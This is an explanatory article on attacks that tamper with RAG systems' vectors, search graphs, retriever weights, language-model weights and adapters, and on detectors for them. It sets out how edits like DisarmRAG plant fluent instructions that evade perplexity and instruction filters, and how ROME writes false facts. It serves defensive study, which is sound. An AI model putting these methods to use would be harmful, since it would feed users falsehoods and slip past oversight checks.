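# Detecting attacks that alter an AI system's stored knowledge without changing its text

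## What can be altered in an AI system's knowledge without changing its text?

The knowledge base of a question-answering AI system consists of the documents it can consult, the index it uses to find them, and the facts stored in its parameters during training. The documents are text, but the index and parameters are numbers, and someone who changes those numbers can make the system give false answers while every document stays readable and true. Neither a person reviewing the documents nor a program scanning them will find anything wrong.

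Training gives a language model, the program that writes the answers, billions of numbers called weights or parameters. The model's knowledge of the world is stored in these weights and stops growing when training ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this limit by fetching passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model along with the question. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the standard design for company assistants and open-domain question answering, and notes that such systems by default trust every passage they retrieve.

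### One question through a RAG system

Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers customers from the shop's policy documents. The system splits the documents into passages in advance and uses a retriever, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to compute an embedding, or vector, for each passage. These vectors can be long, and *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on vectors of 3,072 numbers each. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The system keeps all the vectors in a vector index, together with a structure for searching them quickly.

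A customer now asks how long she has to return something she bought online. The retriever turns her question into a vector as well, and the system looks for the stored vectors closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

cos θ = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose one passage gives a return period of sixty days for online orders, and its vector lies 30 degrees from the question's, giving a cosine of 0.866. Another passage gives fourteen days for purchases at the outlet store, and its vector lies 35 degrees away, giving a cosine of 0.819. The online passage ranks first because its cosine is higher. The system then puts the top passages into the language model's input, in some systems after another model re-sorts them, and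 the customer gets the right answer, sixty days.

Both passages are true, but if the outlet passage had come first and the system had passed on only that one, the customer might well have got the false answer "fourteen days". Five degrees separate the two outcomes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) stress in *Signed but Steerable* that the system chooses passages using only their vectors. The search step does not check that a vector still matches its text.

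### The parts an attacker can change

The stored vectors are the most direct target. Each is kept beside its passage, but most stores don't enforce a match between the two, so someone with write access could move the outlet passage's vector a little over five degrees towards the question without changing the passage. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) examined the defences in the major vector-database products. These products secure logins, encryption and transport, but they do not appear to provide default controls for checking where a vector came from or for recording later changes in a tamper-evident way. Companies' tools for detecting leaked data don't help either, because they scan documents and network traffic but not the content of vectors.

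The search structure is a less obvious target. Comparing a question with every stored vector takes too long in a large index, so most systems search only part of it. A common structure is a graph in which each vector has a list of near neighbours. The search starts at a fixed entry point, measures how far that vector's neighbours are from the question, moves to the closest one and repeats. It then returns the closest vectors it found. HNSW, a layered version of this graph, runs in Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service, Elasticsearch and MongoDB Vector Search, according to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026).

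A graph search can return only the passages it reaches by following links. If someone deletes the links that lead to the online-returns passage, the passage drops out of every result, although its text and vector are unchanged. Zhou and colleagues worry about a similar problem, in which a cloud host skips neighbours or stops the search early to save computation. Both are hard to detect because even a graph search run correctly on an intact graph misses some of the nearest passages, so one missing result is weak evidence of either.

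An attacker can also alter the weights of the retriever, which determine how close a question's vector is to a passage's. With altered weights, the same text yields a different vector, so the attacker can move a chosen question close to a chosen passage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on two popular open retrievers in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026). If the victim builds the index with the altered retriever, recomputing the stored vectors won't reveal the attack, because the same altered model will produce the same vectors.

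An attacker can also alter the language model's own weights. Researchers developed knowledge editing so that developers could correct a model without retraining it. It changes the weights directly to replace a fact while leaving most others alone. Liu and colleagues trace these methods from ROME, which changes the parameters that carry a single factual association, to MEMIT, which writes many associations at once. The methods don't require the new fact to be true, so an attacker can use them to insert false ones.

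The last part is the adapter. Engineers who want to customise a language model often leave its weights frozen and train a small add-on file, in most cases by a method named low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where the model has a large matrix of weights W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices A and B, and the model then computes with

W′ = W + AB^T

If W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, it holds about 58.7 million numbers. With a rank of 2, meaning that A and B have two columns each, the adapter needs only 36,864 numbers to change it, so the file is small and easy to share. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that users have uploaded hundreds of thousands of adapters to public hubs such as Hugging Face, and that people often merge them into a model after at most a quick sanity check.

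### Parametric RAG, where the documents become adapters

In ordinary RAG there is at least a passage that someone could read next to the answer. Parametric RAG removes it from the model's input. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the design in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, turn each document into an adapter of its own. The language model first rewrites the document and composes three question-and-answer pairs from it, and a short training run on this material produces the adapter. When a question comes in, the system still retrieves the most relevant documents, three in their experiments, but it then fetches their adapters in place of their text. It adds the adapters up, with a scaling factor α,

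ΔW = α (A₁B₁^T + A₂B₂^T + A₃B₃^T)

and applies the sum to the model's weights for as long as it takes to answer. The model receives the bare question. For Llama-3-8B, a model of about eight billion parameters, each document becomes roughly 2.36 million numbers, or 4.72 megabytes.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the method had an F1 score of 0.393 with Llama-3-8B, against 0.337 for ordinary RAG. F1 rewards overlap with the reference answer and penalises extra words. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, suspected that short answers were inflating the method's score. When they checked only whether the right answer was present, the method no longer had a consistent advantage. Using adapters and text together worked best.

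They also rate adapters as lossier and harder to interpret than text, which matters more for detection. Nobody can read an adapter's contents directly, and even an untampered one loses some detail, so a wrong answer is not by itself evidence of tampering. A document and its adapter can also stop matching, just as a passage and its vector can.

*FedMosaic* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of this scheme for organisations such as hospitals that may not share records. Each organisation trains adapters on its own documents and uploads only the adapters, so the central server has no text to scan. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (Su, Mo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the one-adapter-per-document scheme with a small shared set of adapters and a table that gives each document its own mixture of them. Changing one shared adapter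 would then presumably affect many documents, while changing one row of the table would affect only one.

As of late 2026, there appear to be no published poisoning attacks on parametric RAG. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 works on attacks from May 2020 to April 2026 and describes none against it. The survey excludes attacks confined to model parameters, but an attack on retrieved adapters would arguably have qualified. I don't think this gap in the literature is evidence that parametric RAG is safe.

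*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* is the closest demonstration. It shows that poisoned training data can reliably give an ordinary adapter a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature. Parametric RAG loads adapters for every question, but few people run such systems yet, which probably explains the lack of a closer demonstration.

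### Planting text, for comparison

Most published attacks on RAG are simpler and only add documents that contain the false claim. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines this text poisoning as changing the knowledge base from D to D ∪ D_poi, where D_poi is the set of planted documents, while leaving the retriever and the language model unchanged.

The standard example is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2025. According to Munir and colleagues, each planted document combines text that resembles the target question, which raises the document's ranking, with text that states the false answer. Five such documents per question produced the attacker's intended answer more than 90% of the time. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) cites the same result as 90%. When Munir and colleagues ran the attack against an undefended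 system, it succeeded less often but still most of the time, at 67%, 87% and 64% on three question sets. Newer work such as *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses only one document.

All these attacks leave a false sentence in the knowledge base, where someone can find it. Research has concentrated on this kind of attack. Of the 64 works on attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 cover attacks that mainly insert content before retrieval, and only five cover attacks that mainly manipulate the query, the ranking or the retriever.

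### What access each alteration needs

| What changes | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Documents (text poisoning) | Add documents, for instance through a public page that the system collects |
| Stored vectors | Write to the index, or publish passages with ready-made vectors that the victim loads |
| Search structure | Control the machine that holds the index, or write to its files |
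| Retriever weights | Replace the model file, or offer an altered copy that the victim downloads |
| Language model weights | The same, for the language model |
| Adapters | Offer an adapter that the victim merges, or write to the store of document adapters |

Many systems load vectors that somebody else computed, so an attacker may not need direct write access to a system's index. Publishers ship the vectors along with the text because embedding is slow on small machines. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. In their study, the attacker is a compromised publisher, an insider who holds a signing key, or anyone who can write to the vector store, and in each case the text passes review.

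*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) further considers attackers with less access. The strongest attacker can export every vector in the target database. Weaker attackers can export only some of the vectors, or none but know which retriever the target uses. The weakest has no access to the target and instead uploads a poisoned copy of a public dataset that comes with its vectors. The attack attaches harmful content to the vectors it adds, so it leaves text that a defender could find. However, an attacker could equally well use a public dataset to distribute poisoned vectors attached to true passages.

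Altered models spread by the same route. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads an open retriever, changes it and republishes it on a hub. They counted 4,463 public repositories under GitHub's RAG topic in June 2026. The attacker needs no rights on the victim's system, only for the victim to choose the altered copy, and access control on the document store cannot prevent that choice.

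### How researchers look for alterations, and how they keep score

Detection methods fall into three groups. Content scanning checks the text of documents or retrieved passages for signs of attack. Parameter auditing checks weights, stored vectors, or activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input). Behavioural testing checks what the system retrieves and answers.

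The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of target questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. A target question is one whose answer or retrieved passages the attacker wants to control. Papers define the intended result differently. Munir and colleagues count a success when the false answer appears in the generated text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis count a hijack when the attacker's chosen passage replaces the right one in first place, and they include only questions where the right passage came first before the attack. A language model may still answer correctly after a hijack, so success rates from different papers often cannot be compared directly.

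A false positive is a clean item that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. In an index of a million vectors with ten altered ones, a false positive rate of only 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, which someone has to sort through to find the ten.

Many detectors give each item a score and leave the user to set the threshold for an alarm. AUROC measures how well such a detector ranks items, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random altered item scores above a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. If three altered items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean items score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the altered item scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, for an AUROC of about 92%. Yet a threshold of 0.5 would miss one of the three altered items and flag one of the four clean ones.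 Even with a high AUROC, whether a detector's alarms are usable in practice depends on the threshold and on how rare altered items are.

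## How do attacks on retriever and model weights work?

An attacker can alter a retriever's weights so that certain questions bring up certain passages, or a language model's weights so that certain questions get certain answers. The model has to work normally the rest of the time, because users soon replace one that doesn't. The attacks differ mainly in how they select the questions they affect, and this largely determines what a defender can find.

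### Backdoors from fine-tuning

The earlier attacks on retrievers rely on fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples. If some of those examples pair a trigger, the feature that sets off a backdoor, with the attacker's passages, the retriever learns that pairing. Liu and colleagues review three such backdoors. BaD-DPR uses subtle grammatical patterns as triggers. TrojanRAG trains the retriever to match triggers with prepared passages. Clop and Teglia's *Backdoored Retrievers* (2024) describes a compromised fine-tuning process that causes the retriever to keep returning documents containing instructions for the language model.

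Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) re-ran TrojanRAG in *DisarmRAG* with two kinds of trigger, rare letter strings and everyday phrases such as "Can you tell me?". They took their target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia. The backdoor produced the attacker's answer for 65% of these questions in its best configuration, though this figure comes from researchers presenting a rival attack. They treated BaD-DPR as the same type of attack and did not measure it separately.

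The fine-tuned backdoor measurably changed the retriever's performance on ordinary questions. On Natural Questions, the altered retriever placed 79.6% of the relevant passages among its first hundred results, slightly more than the original's 77.3%. On two other question sets, its score fell by about seven percentage points. Someone who tested it only on Natural Questions would have thought it had improved, but comparing it with a trusted copy on other subjects would have shown that something was wrong.

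### Why an edit disturbs fewer questions

Two newer attacks, DisarmRAG and CAREAttack, make a calculated change to a small part of the retriever's weights instead of fine-tuning them. Dai and colleagues posted DisarmRAG in August 2025, revised it in July 2026 and are due to present it at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. Liu and colleagues followed with CAREAttack in June 2026.

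To see how such a change can affect one question and spare others, consider a single matrix W inside the model, which turns an incoming vector x into Wx. Suppose the attacker adds to W the product of two vectors, d and u. The output becomes

(W + d uᵀ) x = Wx + (u · x) d

The output shifts in the direction of d, by an amount that depends on how far x points along u. If x is at right angles to u, the output doesn't change.

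Suppose W doubles the first number of a vector and triples the second, and let u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 5). The target input (1, 0) gave (2, 0) before the edit and gives (2, 5) after it, a change of d. The unrelated input (0, 1) gives (0, 3) both before and after. The input (0.6, 0.8), which lies partly along u, gave (1.2, 2.4) before and gives (1.2, 5.4) after, a change of 0.6d.

This is a rank-one change. A change of rank r is the sum of r such products, so it can respond to at most r directions in the input, out of the hundreds or thousands that a model uses. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. It adjusts many matrices at once, in whatever directions reduce the training error, and changes how the model processes nearly all inputs.

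Real questions have a lot in common, so even a low-rank change will disturb all of them if it responds to something they share. Dai and colleagues tested this by removing the part of their method that limits how far the vectors of questions may move. The edit was still low-rank, but the retriever's recall on Natural Questions (the share of relevant passages found in its first hundred results) fell by 67 percentage points, almost as much as the 74 points it lost under direct fine-tuning. With the limit in place, recall fell by about one point.

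Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They compared their edit with LoRA fine-tuning, which also makes low-rank changes, by measuring the average number of correct passages in the top five for questions outside the attack. On Natural Questions, with the popular open retriever BGE-M3, LoRA shifted this average by 0.44 and the edit shifted it by 0.02. Other questions stay undisturbed when the attacker points the change away from what those questions share, and low rank mainly makes this easier.

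### DisarmRAG: delivering an instruction

DisarmRAG is motivated by a weakness of text poisoning. Operators often instruct the language model to check the retrieved passages or draw on its own knowledge. In tests by Dai and colleagues, such instructions cut the average success rate of text-only attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%.

Better retrieval would not have helped these attacks much. The strongest was a version of PoisonedRAG that uses the retriever's weights to craft its text. On Natural Questions, its passages already filled all five places in the language model's input, but GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer only 48% of the time. TrojanRAG's rate was 41% to 42% when its trigger retrieved only false passages.

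DisarmRAG alters the retriever so that it delivers a short instruction discouraging the language model from checking what it receives. The instruction is unrelated to the question, so an unaltered retriever would rank it far below the relevant passages. The altered retriever places it in the top five, along with passages that state the false answer. The attacker has to plant both the instruction and the false passages in the knowledge base.

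For the main experiment, Dai and colleagues drew 100 questions with short, definite answers from each of three datasets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage; and MS MARCO, which consists of Bing searches. They used Contriever, an open model, as the retriever and instructed the language model to check its sources. They counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the attacker's answer and left out the correct one. This is stricter than the usual rule, which also counts outputs that mention the false answer in order to reject it.

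With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, DisarmRAG succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 48% for the best text-only attack. The gap was similar on MS MARCO (87% compared with 43%) and smaller on HotpotQA (84% compared with 59%). Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. DeepSeek R1 gave the attacker's answer on 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

These figures come from a hundred different retrievers, because Dai and colleagues edited the model separately for each question. An attacker who publishes an altered retriever on a model hub would probably want that one file to cover more than one question. When the researchers edited a single retriever for 25 target questions, the most they tried, success on Natural Questions fell to 78%. The attack was also weaker on two other retrievers, reaching 75% on SimCSE and 73% on GTE with a single target. The headline result is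 therefore close to a best case for the attacker, although even the lower figures are well above what planted text achieved alone.

The subject of a question triggers DisarmRAG, so the attack needs no special trigger word. When Dai and colleagues had a language model reword each target question in five ways, the planted instruction still appeared in the top five results more than 99% of the time. This helps a defender a little, because a test question has to be about the right subject but doesn't have to match the attacker's wording.

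The attack leaves traces in the knowledge base and in the weights. The planted instruction and the false passages are readable in the knowledge base. Dai and colleagues designed the edit to move the instruction's vector while keeping the vectors of questions nearly in place. Someone with a trusted copy of the retriever could presumably compute each passage's vector with both models and look for one that had moved much further than the rest. Without that comparison there is less evidence of the attack, and simple checks of text, weights and benchmark scores revealed little in the researchers' tests.

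A trusted copy may be hard to identify, though. Dai and colleagues counted more than 355 fine-tuned and 67 compressed variants of BGE-M3 alone. Many serve a particular language or profession, and developers adopt them expecting different behavior from the original. An attacker can also upload new versions with new target questions, so a clean result for one version doesn't show that the next is clean.

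### CAREAttack: a hundred questions in one file

CAREAttack is closer to what an attacker would publish. For each of the same three datasets, Liu and colleagues edited 100 target questions into a single retriever as one batch. They used BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, both newer than Contriever. Each question had five planted passages supporting a false answer, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages.

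Editing many questions at once is harder than editing one, because questions that the model represents similarly may require different changes, which partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues separate conflicting questions before computing the edit, then adjust the result to restore normal behaviour elsewhere. With the Qwen retriever, the average number of planted passages in the top five rose from 2.65 to 4.93 on Natural Questions and from 1.87 to 4.84 on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, the average could rise only slightly because it was already 4.72 with the unaltered retriever.

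PoisonedRAG's specially crafted text did nearly as well with an unaltered retriever, at 4.57 on Natural Questions and 4.29 on MS MARCO. The main advantage of editing the retriever is that the planted passages can be plain prose. One target question was whether an IRA, an American individual retirement account, is the same as a 403(b), a plan that employers offer. PoisonedRAG's passages began with stray code and foreign characters, followed by the false claim that the two are the same. CAREAttack's five passages made the same claim in fluent English.

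Liu and colleagues also measured how much the edit adds to the effect of planting text. The table shows the share of target questions for which the output of the language model Mistral-7B contained the false answer.

| Dataset | Clean knowledge base | Planted passages, original retriever | Planted passages, altered retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7% | 94% | 96% |
| Natural Questions | 3% | 73% | 98% |
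| MS MARCO | 3% | 47% | 93% |

The planted text accounted for almost all of the attack's success on HotpotQA, but editing the retriever nearly doubled the success rate on MS MARCO, because the original retriever had left most of the planted passages out of the top five.

CAREAttack's 98% on Natural Questions is not evidence that it beats DisarmRAG's 94%. Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, an old and small model, only for a concise answer. Dai and colleagues found that text attacks do best with this kind of prompt. PoisonedRAG succeeded 91% of the time against GPT-4o mini when the operator asked only for brevity, and 44% when the operator asked the model to check the passages and use its own knowledge. CAREAttack delivers false passages without an instruction, so its success would probably fall similarly with the second prompt.

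The edit changes three matrices near the output end of the Qwen retriever, which hold 9.4 million of its 596 million weights, or 1.6%. Comparing the model with a trusted copy would show that only these matrices differ. If a customer had fine-tuned the model in the meantime, the comparison would be harder to interpret, because harmless training changes weights too.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the attack. Liu and colleagues trained the altered retriever further on harmless data, and the attack kept between 81.5% and 94.3% of its gain in planted passages. However, they applied LoRA to different matrices, so this training never adjusted the edited ones. Retraining the whole model might remove more of that gain.

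### Writing a false fact into a language model

Edits to a language model use the same arithmetic. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, and editing methods treat one matrix in that block as a kind of lookup table. The vector that goes in, the key, represents a subject, for example the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The vector that comes out, the value, carries information that the model associates with her. ROME, a method from 2022, changes one such matrix in one layer. If k is the key for Darrieux and v′ is a value that leads the model to give her mother tongue as English, the edited matrix is

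W′ = W + (v′ − Wk) uᵀ, with u chosen so that u · k = 1

Multiplying W′ by k gives v′, so the model now has the false association. The added term is one column times one row, so it is a rank-one change like the one in the earlier example. Keys that overlap little with u produce almost the same values as before. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers.

Here too the subject is the trigger, so any user who asks about it may get the false answer. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in their essay *Position* that editing poses serious safety risks. They estimate that ROME changes at most 1% of a model's weights and MEMIT at most 3.4%. They also point out that users who notice a wrong answer will probably assume it is an ordinary AI mistake.

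In an early demonstration called PoisonGPT (2023), the company Mithril Security hid an altered language model on Hugging Face to show how it could spread fake news. Dai and colleagues report that such targeted changes lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by less than 0.1%.

Researchers have since used editing to do more than insert single false facts. Youssef and colleagues describe a backdoor that took only 15 examples and two minutes of computation to insert and survived later fine-tuning. Other work they cite found that editing one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased bias in most other categories, such as race and religion, and that editing in one unethical response weakened a model's safety training on unrelated topics. These side effects don't help an attacker who wants to change one fact, and they give a defender more behavior to check for signs of an edit.

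Researchers disagree about how much an edit affects the rest of a model. Youssef and colleagues say that most editing methods have few side effects. They acknowledge that some single ROME edits made a model collapse into incoherent output, and that long series of edits made models forget earlier ones, but they argue that later versions largely fix both problems.

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *EditRisk-Bench*. They used ROME to write false facts into three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, and the models adopted 87% to 99% of these facts. General abilities barely changed. After misinformation edits, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on a set of yes/no questions and from 33.0% to 31.9% on Natural Questions. But the models kept only 41% to 50% of their earlier answers on control questions, which the edits should not have affected.

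These findings are compatible if the control questions are closer to the edited facts than the benchmark questions are. That seems likely, although the benchmark's definition of a control question doesn't require it. If so, a general benchmark is a poor way to look for an edit, and questions about neighbouring facts are better.

Models also reason poorly with edited facts. In one set of ROME edits, Llama-3-8B repeated every false fact when asked directly, but its accuracy on questions that combined the edited fact with others rose only from 16% to 21%. An edited model may therefore state the false fact in one answer and contradict it in the next. Accuracy on combined questions was higher, at 46%, for edits that resembled real changes in the world, so a plausible falsehood may leave fewer contradictions to find.

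Mao and colleagues also report high success rates on closed models such as GPT-4. Those results come from methods that put the false fact into the prompt without changing the weights, so they are not evidence about altered weights.

### Which attacks leave no suspicious text?

DisarmRAG leaves a planted instruction and falsehoods in the knowledge base. CAREAttack left five false passages per question in Liu and colleagues' tests, and TrojanRAG also depended on planted passages in Dai and colleagues' tests. The text may read naturally, but someone who checked it against the facts could still find the false statements.

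An altered retriever could also work using only documents already in the collection, for instance by swapping the two true return-policy passages in the shop example. Liu and colleagues include this case in their threat model, with the example of an e-commerce platform that alters its own retriever to promote certain products. But they planted the target passages in all their experiments, so they did not measure how often promoting existing text would produce a false answer. Promoting existing text can only produce a false answer if the collection already contains a passage that misleads when it appears in the wrong place.

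Pushing a true passage out of the results may have a milder effect. For the question about retirement accounts, the unaltered retriever happened to return five harmless passages that didn't answer it, and the language model replied that it didn't know. An attacker who only suppresses passages might often get the same reply. That could still do damage if, for instance, the missing passage was a safety warning.

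An attacker can plant a false fact by editing the language model's weights, without adding or changing any text. In a RAG system, the edited model still receives true passages, which may contradict the false fact. Whether it follows them could depend on the same instructions that weakened text poisoning. Telling a model to check passages against its own knowledge helps when that knowledge is accurate, but if an attacker has altered it, the instruction could lead the model to reject a true passage.

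## What can scanning the text still catch?

Content scanners read the passages in a knowledge base, or those the system has just retrieved, and flag any that look planted. Researchers built most of them to stop text poisoning, but they can also hinder some attacks on a retriever's weights, because DisarmRAG and CAREAttack both used planted text to produce false answers. If the attacker plants nothing and only changes which true passages the system retrieves, a scanner has very little to detect.

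### Perplexity and lexical density

Text that a program has optimised for a high rank often contains strings that nobody would write. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability p, based on the tokens before it. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

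Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a stray string with a probability of 1/1,024 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 16.

Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, not words like "the" and "of". "The parcel arrived at the shop on Monday" has four content words out of eight, so its density is 0.5. Dai and colleagues measured a density of 0.47 and a perplexity of 35 for normal text. They measured a density of 0.64 and a perplexity of 2,818 for text produced by GASLITE, an attack that appends optimised strings to a passage.

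Neither number depends on whether the text is true. A language model can state a falsehood in ordinary prose, and Munir and colleagues note that such passages are often more fluent than real web pages. These checks therefore work against optimised strings but do little against well-written false claims.

### Passages that match the question too well

Planted passages tend to be packed with words from both the target question and the false answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this to detect planted text. In their method, FilterRAG, a small language model first answers the question from each retrieved passage separately. The program then counts how often words from the question or that answer, or words close to them in meaning, occur in the passage:

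density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

FilterRAG scores a passage by dividing the number of times matching words occur by the number of different words in the passage, and drops it if the score is 0.2 or more. A passage with ten such occurrences and 25 different words scores 0.4 and is dropped, while one with eight occurrences and 80 different words scores 0.1 and is kept.

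With GPT-3.5 writing the answers, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 82% to 9% on MS MARCO and from 94% to 8% on HotpotQA. The 8% on HotpotQA is about as low as the rate could go, because the model gave the answer the attacker wanted to 8% of those questions even when nobody had planted anything.

The filter also drops some legitimate passages. On Natural Questions, accuracy with the filter was 75.6%, compared with 83.1% for an unattacked system without it. In tests with GPT-4 on MS MARCO, lowering the filter's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 cut accuracy from 84% to 62%, while raising it to 0.3 increased the attack's success rate from 9% to 20%. A second version of the method feeds several measures, including perplexity, to a trained classifier. It lost less accuracy, reaching 81.1% on Natural Questions.

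Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, with half of the retrieved passages planted. In a real system nearly all retrieved passages are legitimate, so wrongly dropping them would matter more. A short help-page entry that repeats a customer's question and answers it in one line would probably score high too.

TRIS, the defence by Munir and colleagues, combines up to three checks:

- The system fetches 50 passages, computes new vectors for them with a second embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
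- It compares the question with the first twenty tokens of each remaining passage and drops near-copies, because PoisonedRAG's passages often open with the question itself.
- An optional, slower check has a language model answer the question from its own knowledge, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer.

In the default configuration, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 3% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA and 4% on MS MARCO, from between 64% and 87% without a defence. On Natural Questions, the comparison with the question cut the rate to 4% by itself, while clustering alone left it at 33%.

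This success is narrower than it looks from the headline numbers. Rewording the planted text raised the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 32%, or to 15% with the language-model check switched on. Clustering also requires an operator to retrieve far more passages than the language model will eventually read. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

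The language-model check relies on the model's own knowledge, which is a weakness if the model's weights have been altered. When Munir and colleagues asked about ten events after the model's training, the check made no judgement and dropped nothing, which is harmless. They did not study attacks on the language model's weights, but an edited model could reject true passages, as it could when told to check its sources. Running the check on a separate, trusted model should avoid this problem.

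### Passages that drive the answer

Another approach is to measure how strongly the retrieved passages push the language model towards a particular answer. The TRACE method, from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), calculates how much a small change in each token's vector would affect the probability that the model starts a confident answer, with words such as "Yes, the answer is:".

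influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, x_N)‖, with the gradient taken over xᵢ

TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. In its balanced setting, it looks for a word or phrase that recurs in at least four of the five retrieved passages. It then measures influence again with that word or phrase as the target, and raises an alarm if influential tokens recur in at least three passages. The calculation requires the language model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model can't run it on that model.

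In this setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. In 81% of attacks, it also identified at least part of the false answer, which would help an investigator.

However, honest passages can also agree with each other. Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean cases in which at least three passages supported the right answer, and TRACE raised false alarms in 39% of its runs on them. Even its ordinary false alarm rate of 13% is high for routine use. At that rate, if one question in a thousand were under attack, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it detected. The researchers recommend it only as a first screen, and they do not claim to have validated it against attacks that rely on a single planted document.

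### When an altered retriever delivers planted text

DisarmRAG's planted instruction can be plain English because the altered retriever ranks it highly. Dai and colleagues compared DisarmRAG with HotFlip, which replaces a few of the instruction's tokens, and GASLITE, which appends a string to it. Both optimise the instruction's text and leave the retriever unchanged. The scanner removed instructions that scored outside the range of harmless ones. The table shows the attack success rate on Natural Questions.

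| Attack | Perplexity of the instruction | No check | Perplexity check | Lexical density check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 163 | 54% | 41% | 53% |
| GASLITE | 2,818 | 83% | 35% | 37% |
| DisarmRAG | 36 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The perplexity check removed every GASLITE instruction. The remaining 35% success rate presumably came from the planted false passages, which the check left in place. PoisonedRAG's simplest passages, with no instruction, succeeded 39% of the time in the same setup. DisarmRAG's instruction reads like normal text, so neither check affected it. A filter that combined perplexity, a second fluency score and lexical density only reduced DisarmRAG's success rate to 89%.

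Operators can also have a language model reword each question before retrieval, in case an attack depends on the exact wording. This cut DisarmRAG's success rate from 94% to 82.8% on Natural Questions and from about 87% to 81% on MS MARCO, but made almost no difference on HotpotQA (84% before and 85% after). Success fell on the first two datasets because the retriever found the false passages less often. Those passages depend more on the question's wording than the edited link to the instruction does.

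An instruction filter looks for text that addresses the language model, such as a command to disregard earlier directions. Dai and colleagues argue that filters based on fixed patterns would have trouble with DisarmRAG because its instructions have no uniform wording, but they don't report testing one. When they told the language model to ignore any instructions in the retrieved passages, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on four models.

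Planted instructions don't have to look like commands. In one experiment, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used an editorial note stating that the collection did not contain the requested information. A reviewer could easily approve such a note, and it would do little harm until someone altered its vector so that the system retrieved it for the wrong questions.

TrustRAG, an earlier defence, did better at first. It clusters the retrieved passages and consolidates their content to filter out suspicious ones before the language model answers. This reduced DisarmRAG's success rate to 21.83%, close to PoisonedRAG's 18%, but an adapted version of the attack recovered most of its success. Dai and colleagues don't explain the initial fall. One plausible reason is that an instruction about how to answer differs so much from passages about, say, retirement accounts that it stands out when a defence compares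 them. TRIS might benefit from the same difference, but its published tests cover only text poisoning.

Scanners may detect the false passages more easily than the instruction. Perplexity checks and comparisons with the question would probably miss CAREAttack's fluent passages, but TRACE checks for the kind of repetition they contain. DisarmRAG typically filled about four of the five retrieved places with false passages, which would just meet TRACE's threshold. TRACE's published results include neither attack, so it would be useful to test it on both.

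### When every passage is true

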